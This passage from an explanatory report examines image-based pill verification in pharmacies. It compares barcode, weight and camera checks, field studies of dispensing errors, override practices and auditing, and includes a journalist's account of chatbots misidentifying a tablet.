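The experiments used only pills on the model's list, so they don't show how pharmacists would respond to advice about an unlisted pill. If a new manufacturer's tablet set off a false alarm for every correctly filled vial, pharmacists might learn to ignore the alert and then miss a real misfill involving the same tablet.

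If the model instead mistook the new tablet for the listed product on the label, the pharmacist would see four green ticks and might well see a solid green histogram. The closest cases in the 2025 trial were the two misfills that the model approved with high certainty, which pharmacists accepted in 12 of 60 decisions.

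## Systems in use: pharmacy counters, phone apps and chatbots

The pharmacists in these experiments had only photographs and the model's advice. In a working pharmacy, a scanner has usually read the stock bottle's barcode, and a machine may have counted or weighed the tablets, before the pharmacist looks at the vial. An image check's value therefore depends partly on which misfills these other checks miss.

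### What current products check

Some products sold as artificial intelligence for pharmacies don't check which pill is in the tray. Outcomes' *PillCount* describes an iPad-based pill counter that scans the bottle's barcode, counts the pills with the camera and stores the picture for up to ten years. Outcomes claims over 99% accuracy, presumably for counting, and lists pill identification as a future feature.

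Other products inspect machine-packed pouches that hold a patient's tablets for one time of day. McKesson Canada's *PACVision C* describes a unit that uses color recognition and pill verification and keeps pouch images for tracing. The company calls it "immune to distractions or fatigue", but a machine can repeat the same mistake in every pouch.

Eyecon makes a countertop pill counter with a camera above a tray. In July 2026, it announced Optical Pill Verification, a subscription feature for its 9430 model (Eyecon, 2026). The feature checks each pill's size, shape, color and printed markings during the count and alerts staff to discrepancies. It also checks for pills left in the funnel, which could fall into the next prescription.

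Pills can lie side by side on a tray, so a photograph is less likely to miss a stray tablet than it would be with a vial. But the camera still captures only one face of each pill, which may not be marked with the strength. The check also takes place before the pills go into the vial, so it can't catch a label later put on the wrong vial. The 9430 can also photograph the filled vial and its label, so the pharmacist can compare them.

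Eyecon's product manager says the feature can distinguish pills that are nearly identical in size. The company gives no rate of false accepts or false alarms, and Scientist Live's *Intelligent pill counter released by Eyecon* repeats the announcement without adding test results. Without those rates, a pharmacy can't tell how well the feature would distinguish the N3 and N4 paroxetine tablets.

A pharmacy can configure when staff may override an alert, and Eyecon says that override activity remains visible. Staff need overrides because the system may reject a correct tablet from a new supplier. But if they wrongly assume that an alert is another false alarm, overriding it releases a misfill. RxSafe's *Optical Pill Verification (OPV) Adds a New Layer of Accuracy* says the system flags suspect pills for manual review. Neither company description mentions a separate alert for a pill that the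 system doesn't recognize. With such an alert, staff would know to check the product's details before assuming that someone had poured the wrong pill.

RXinsider's *What's The BUZZ?* says the 9430's drug database updates every quarter. If the verification feature relied on that database alone, a tablet launched just after an update could be missing for three months. Eyecon also mentions "medication training" within the normal workflow, which probably means staff can teach the machine a new pill. That would shorten the wait, but if staff taught it from the wrong bottle, it would then reject the right pill.

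Manuals can be more informative about a machine's limits than announcements are. The manual for the older Eyecon 9420 says the machine detects "most" foreign substances and pill variations and doesn't support gel-caps.

### What barcodes, weights and images can catch

The three checks use different evidence. A barcode identifies the package, a scale measures the total weight, and a camera records the pills' appearance.

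| Mistake | Barcode | Weight | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff take and scan the wrong bottle | Catches it | Catches it if the weights differ enough | Catches it if the model can tell the pills apart |
| Staff scan the right bottle but pour from another | Misses it | Catches it if the weights differ enough | Catches it if the model can tell the pills apart |
| The vial holds the right pills but too few | Misses it | Catches a large shortage | Catches it if the camera counts every pill |
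| One wrong tablet falls among the right ones | Misses it | Usually misses it | Catches it if the tablet is visible and the model can tell it apart |
| Staff enter the wrong drug on the label | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

A good enough counterfeit can also pass all three checks, and so can a correctly filled vial that staff hand to the wrong patient.

*Pitfalls of a Drug-Dispensing Audit Support System* (Hayashi, Amemiya and Tomita, 2025) examines a combined barcode and weight check at Sanno Hospital in Japan. The system reads the barcodes on the medicine bag and the drug's packaging, then weighs the contents. It sounds an alarm if the weight is off by more than that of three tablets.

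Suppose a bag should contain n tablets that weigh w each, but someone has put in n tablets that weigh v each. The scale raises no alarm if:

n × |v − w| ≤ 3w

A bag of 30 wrong tablets passes if each weighs within 10% of the right one. With 90 tablets, the limit is about 3.3%, so the same mix-up is easier to catch in a larger prescription. A single stray tablet sets off the alarm only if it weighs more than four times as much as the right one, and a bag that is two tablets short also passes.

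In January 2025, the hospital audited 30,518 prescriptions, and 38 drugs set off false weight warnings. Hayashi and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 0.56%, or about 170 warnings if they calculated it per prescription. The affected drugs were heavier on average, possibly because they come in larger blister sheets that staff have to cut. The researchers recommend adjusting the settings to reduce false warnings, since staff may start to ignore them. But a wider tolerance would let more wrong tablets pass. The study didn't examine missed errors, so it can't show what tolerance would be safe.

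The barcode, scale and camera checks can miss the same misfills, so multiplying their miss rates can understate how many get past all three. If each check independently missed 10% of misfills, all three would miss one in 1,000. But when someone scans one bottle and pours from another, the barcode check always misses the error. If the two tablets look alike, they are probably similar in size and may weigh about the same. The scale might miss half of these misfills and the camera a quarter of those, so one in eight would pass all three checks. These rates are invented for illustration.

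An image check may be most useful where a machine relies on an earlier human step. *The Precision Prescription*, in Pharmacy Times, gives the example of a robotic cabinet that dispenses the wrong strength every time because someone filled it with the wrong pills. A camera at the outlet could reveal the mistake on the first prescription if the two strengths look different enough.

Adding a check can also lead staff to drop another. Pharmacists quoted in *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing* said scanning saved time by replacing a colleague's manual double-check. If a pharmacy dropped the double-check after installing a camera, the camera would have to catch at least as many errors as the colleague did for dispensing to stay as safe.

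### Field studies of barcodes and robots

Lester and colleagues cited a hospital study, *Electronic Inventory Systems and Barcode Technology* (Oldland, Golightly and colleagues, 2015), as evidence that errors had shifted toward wrong strengths and quantities. Pharmacists in the study recorded the errors they found at the final visual check. They found 24 among 15,271 medications (0.157%) before the new technology and 27 among 19,708 (0.137%) with barcode scanning in place. The clear improvement came after the hospital changed its product labels and trained staff more intensively, when pharmacists found 13 errors among 26,200 medications (0.050%).

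Two other hospital studies found no shift toward wrong strengths:

| Errors that staff caught before release | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic dispensing: all errors | 324 of 158,548 (0.204%) | 50 of 114,111 (0.044%) |
| Robotic dispensing: wrong drug or strength | 122 | 1 |
| UK barcode study: all errors | 29 of about 3,700 (0.78%) | 9 of about 4,700 (0.19%) |
| UK barcode study: wrong drug or strength | 7 | 0 |

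The figures for robotic dispensing come from *Evaluating the safety and efficiency of robotic dispensing systems* and compare the first of three periods with the last. The UK figures come from slides by Davidson, hosted by a barcode standards organization. The UK totals are estimates calculated from the percentages on the slides.

Wrong-strength errors almost disappeared in both studies, so Oldland and colleagues' pattern does not hold everywhere. In the robotic study, most remaining errors were wrong quantities. The difference may arise because a robot leaves staff fewer chances to choose the wrong strength, but the equipment and procedures differed in too many ways to be sure. In pharmacies like these, an image model would have few wrong-drug and wrong-strength errors left to catch.

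The American Pharmacists Association reports that the rate of errors that got past staff also fell in the robotic study, from 0.015% to 0.002%. Less careful checking is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop in errors that staff caught, although the errors that got past them were counted only if someone noticed them after release.

*Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow* reports a smaller change after a hospital introduced barcode scanning for giving medicines. The dispensing error rate fell from 0.0063% to 0.0035%. Wrong-drug errors fell by 57% and wrong-dose errors by 43%. Wrong-drug errors made up about 48% of all errors before the change and 37% after, while wrong-dose errors stayed at about a third.

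Australian Pharmacist's *Safety culture vital for reducing hospital dispensing errors* describes a meta-analysis that compared 2,381,253 medicines dispensed with some intervention with 2,295,539 dispensed without one. The risk of error was 53% lower with an intervention. The analysis combined scanners and dispensing machines with measures such as having trained technicians do the final check, so the result doesn't show how much scanning contributed.

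### Checking prescriptions by video

Remote pharmacies offer field evidence about checking pills through a camera, although a person does the checking. Friesner and colleagues compared North Dakota's remote sites with ordinary pharmacies that didn't use video supervision. The 2012 study that Pharmacy Times reported compared the same remote sites with the pharmacies that supervised them.

| Type of pharmacy | Prescriptions | Logged mistakes | Mistakes that reached patients |
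|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sites | 47,078 | 631 (1.34%) | 78 (0.17%) |
| Supervising pharmacies | 62,480 | 895 (1.43%) | 172 (0.28%) |
| Pharmacies without video supervision | 123,346 | 1,002 (0.81%) | 125 (0.10%) |

Remote checking looks safer than checking at the supervising pharmacies and less safe than checking at the unconnected ones. The supervising pharmacists had to watch two workplaces, which may have contributed to their higher error rate. Patients discovered about one in eight logged mistakes at both the remote sites and the unconnected pharmacies, so there is no sign that a larger share got past the video check. But all these figures include data-entry mistakes and leave out errors that nobody noticed.

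The figures for filling are more relevant to an image model. Technicians at the remote sites picked the wrong strength 92 times, or about 2 per 1,000 prescriptions, compared with 26 times, or 0.2 per 1,000, at the unconnected pharmacies. Some of this ninefold difference could come from more diligent logging at the remote sites. If much of it is real, an image check's ability to tell strengths apart matters more at those sites.

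### Incident records, new products and overrides

The North Dakota reporting form had fields for the type of mistake, where it happened and where someone caught it. Its categories included wrong drugs, wrong strengths and wrong labels, but none for a product new to the pharmacy or an alert that staff had overridden. If a pharmacy used the same categories with an image system, a false accept of a new manufacturer's tablet would look like any other wrong-drug error.

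*Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety* (Galt, Fuji and colleagues, 2019) reports a 2008 survey of all 2,195 licensed pharmacists in Nebraska, of whom 535 replied. The replies included 156 reports of errors linked to barcode scanning. Fifty of these concerned overrides or workarounds, such as scanning one stock bottle and then using a second that held a different product. Another 34 concerned incompatible systems, and one pharmacist wrote that medicines from a new manufacturer might not scan. Pharmacists also made 249 reports of errors that scanning had reduced. Neither the 156 nor the 249 is an error rate.

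Goldberg describes other workarounds, including scanning the same pack repeatedly, scanning a photocopy of a barcode and leaving the final scan until later. With cameras, staff could similarly photograph one correctly filled vial several times, or override every alert for a product that the system often rejects.

Low numbers of reported incidents are weak evidence that a system is safe. In the Nebraska survey, 51% of hospital pharmacists reported errors to outside programs, compared with 24% of those in outpatient pharmacies. Galt and colleagues say that software vendors often forbid customers to share screenshots and performance information, and believe that problems with automated dispensing machines go largely unpublished. For comparison, the US Food and Drug Administration received more than 56,000 reports about infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009, which led it to start a program to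 make the pumps safer.

An incident report about an image check should include the labeled NDC, the pill actually in the vial, the system's result and any override. It should also state whether the product was new and which software version was running, and include the photograph if possible. An investigator could then tell whether the model passed a misfill or staff dismissed a correct alert.

### Phone apps and chatbots

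Someone who photographs a loose tablet with a phone usually wants to identify it. Identifying a pill from an image of only one side was hard even for the purpose-built systems in the ePillID test. A general chatbot may have no pill library. It can produce a drug name from patterns in its training data, or it may search the web or a database first, and the answer can look the same to the user either way.

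In Digital Health Insights' *One pill, three chatbots, four answers* (2026), the journalist Jennifer Bresnick reports that her citalopram, an antidepressant, came as round white tablets instead of the brown oblong ones she expected. ChatGPT read the imprint in her photograph as IG and 208 but identified the tablets as ibuprofen 800 mg, a painkiller. When she typed the same imprint into Google, its AI summary correctly named citalopram 40 mg, but ChatGPT then rejected that answer as wrong.

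Claude first treated the two sides of the tablet as two medicines and suggested atenolol 25 mg, a beta-blocker. After a second photograph, it suggested ibuprofen 200 mg. Bresnick had missed one dose by the time her pharmacist settled the question by showing her tablets from the original stock bottle.

This anecdote involves one pill and one user, so it can't show how often chatbots make such mistakes. It isn't a fair comparison between companies either, because Google received the imprint as text while the other two received photographs. The article doesn't give model versions, so nobody can repeat the test on the same systems. The chatbots' quoted explanations of their errors are weak evidence, because a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation without any record of what went wrong.

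The case shows that reading an imprint and looking it up are separate steps. ChatGPT read the characters correctly but named the wrong drug, so a sharper photograph would probably not have helped, though looking up the imprint in a current database could have. Bresnick argues that a chatbot without access to such a database should decline to name the pill and refer the user to a pharmacist.

The chatbot's identification error caused a false alarm because its answer didn't match her prescription label. If the bottle had contained ibuprofen and the chatbot had identified it as citalopram, she might have taken the tablets.

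A proper test of chatbots would name the model versions and use a fixed set of pills, each photographed on both sides. Researchers would repeat each question, because the answers can vary, and record whether the chatbot searched a database. The set should include pills missing from the database and pills with the wrong label, as in a fair test of a pharmacy model.

### Finding errors that raise no alarm

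A false accept may leave no sign, so a pharmacy has to look for it.

Pharmacies can start by checking how the image system handles product changes. Purchase records show when a new NDC arrives or a supplier changes, and staff can compare that date with the date the system was updated to recognize the product. Until that update, the system should flag every vial filled with the new tablet. If the first 20 vials pass without an alert, the system may be misidentifying the tablet as an older one. Staff could check all of these early vials by hand.

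Referral rates are more useful when tracked for each product than for the whole pharmacy. A sudden rise for one product may mean that its appearance has changed, while a rise across all products suggests a problem with the camera or lighting. A fall also needs investigating, because a software update may have raised the system's confidence scores without improving its accuracy. Outcomes says that its counter's software updates automatically and that it replaces the hardware every four to six years. A pharmacy whose image check is updated and replaced in a similar way would need to record the date of each software update and hardware replacement.

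If staff override every alert, they can miss a misfill among the false alarms. Suppose a new tablet sets off alerts on 40 correctly filled vials and one misfill. If staff override all 41 alerts, the log shows a consistent pattern that looks like a system fault. Having a second person compare the imprint before each override would take time, but it could catch the misfill. The pharmacy could then correct the reference image to stop the false alarms.

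Pharmacies can find false accepts directly by auditing accepted fills, but a small random sample will rarely include one. In the earlier illustration of 10,000 prescriptions, the system approved about 9,900 vials, including one misfill. A random audit of 300 of those vials would have about a 3% chance of including the misfill. Auditors would do better to concentrate on new products, known look-alikes and fills with overrides, while keeping a small random sample to find unexpected problems.

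With stored images, a pharmacy can run such audits after the patient has left. A second person or a different model can recheck the images without seeing the first result. A photograph can't settle every case, because the imprint may be face down. A pharmacy can also test the system with deliberate misfills, such as N4 paroxetine in a vial labeled N3, provided staff keep the test vials away from real prescriptions and destroy them afterwards. Staff know what is in every test vial, so they can count the false accepts directly.
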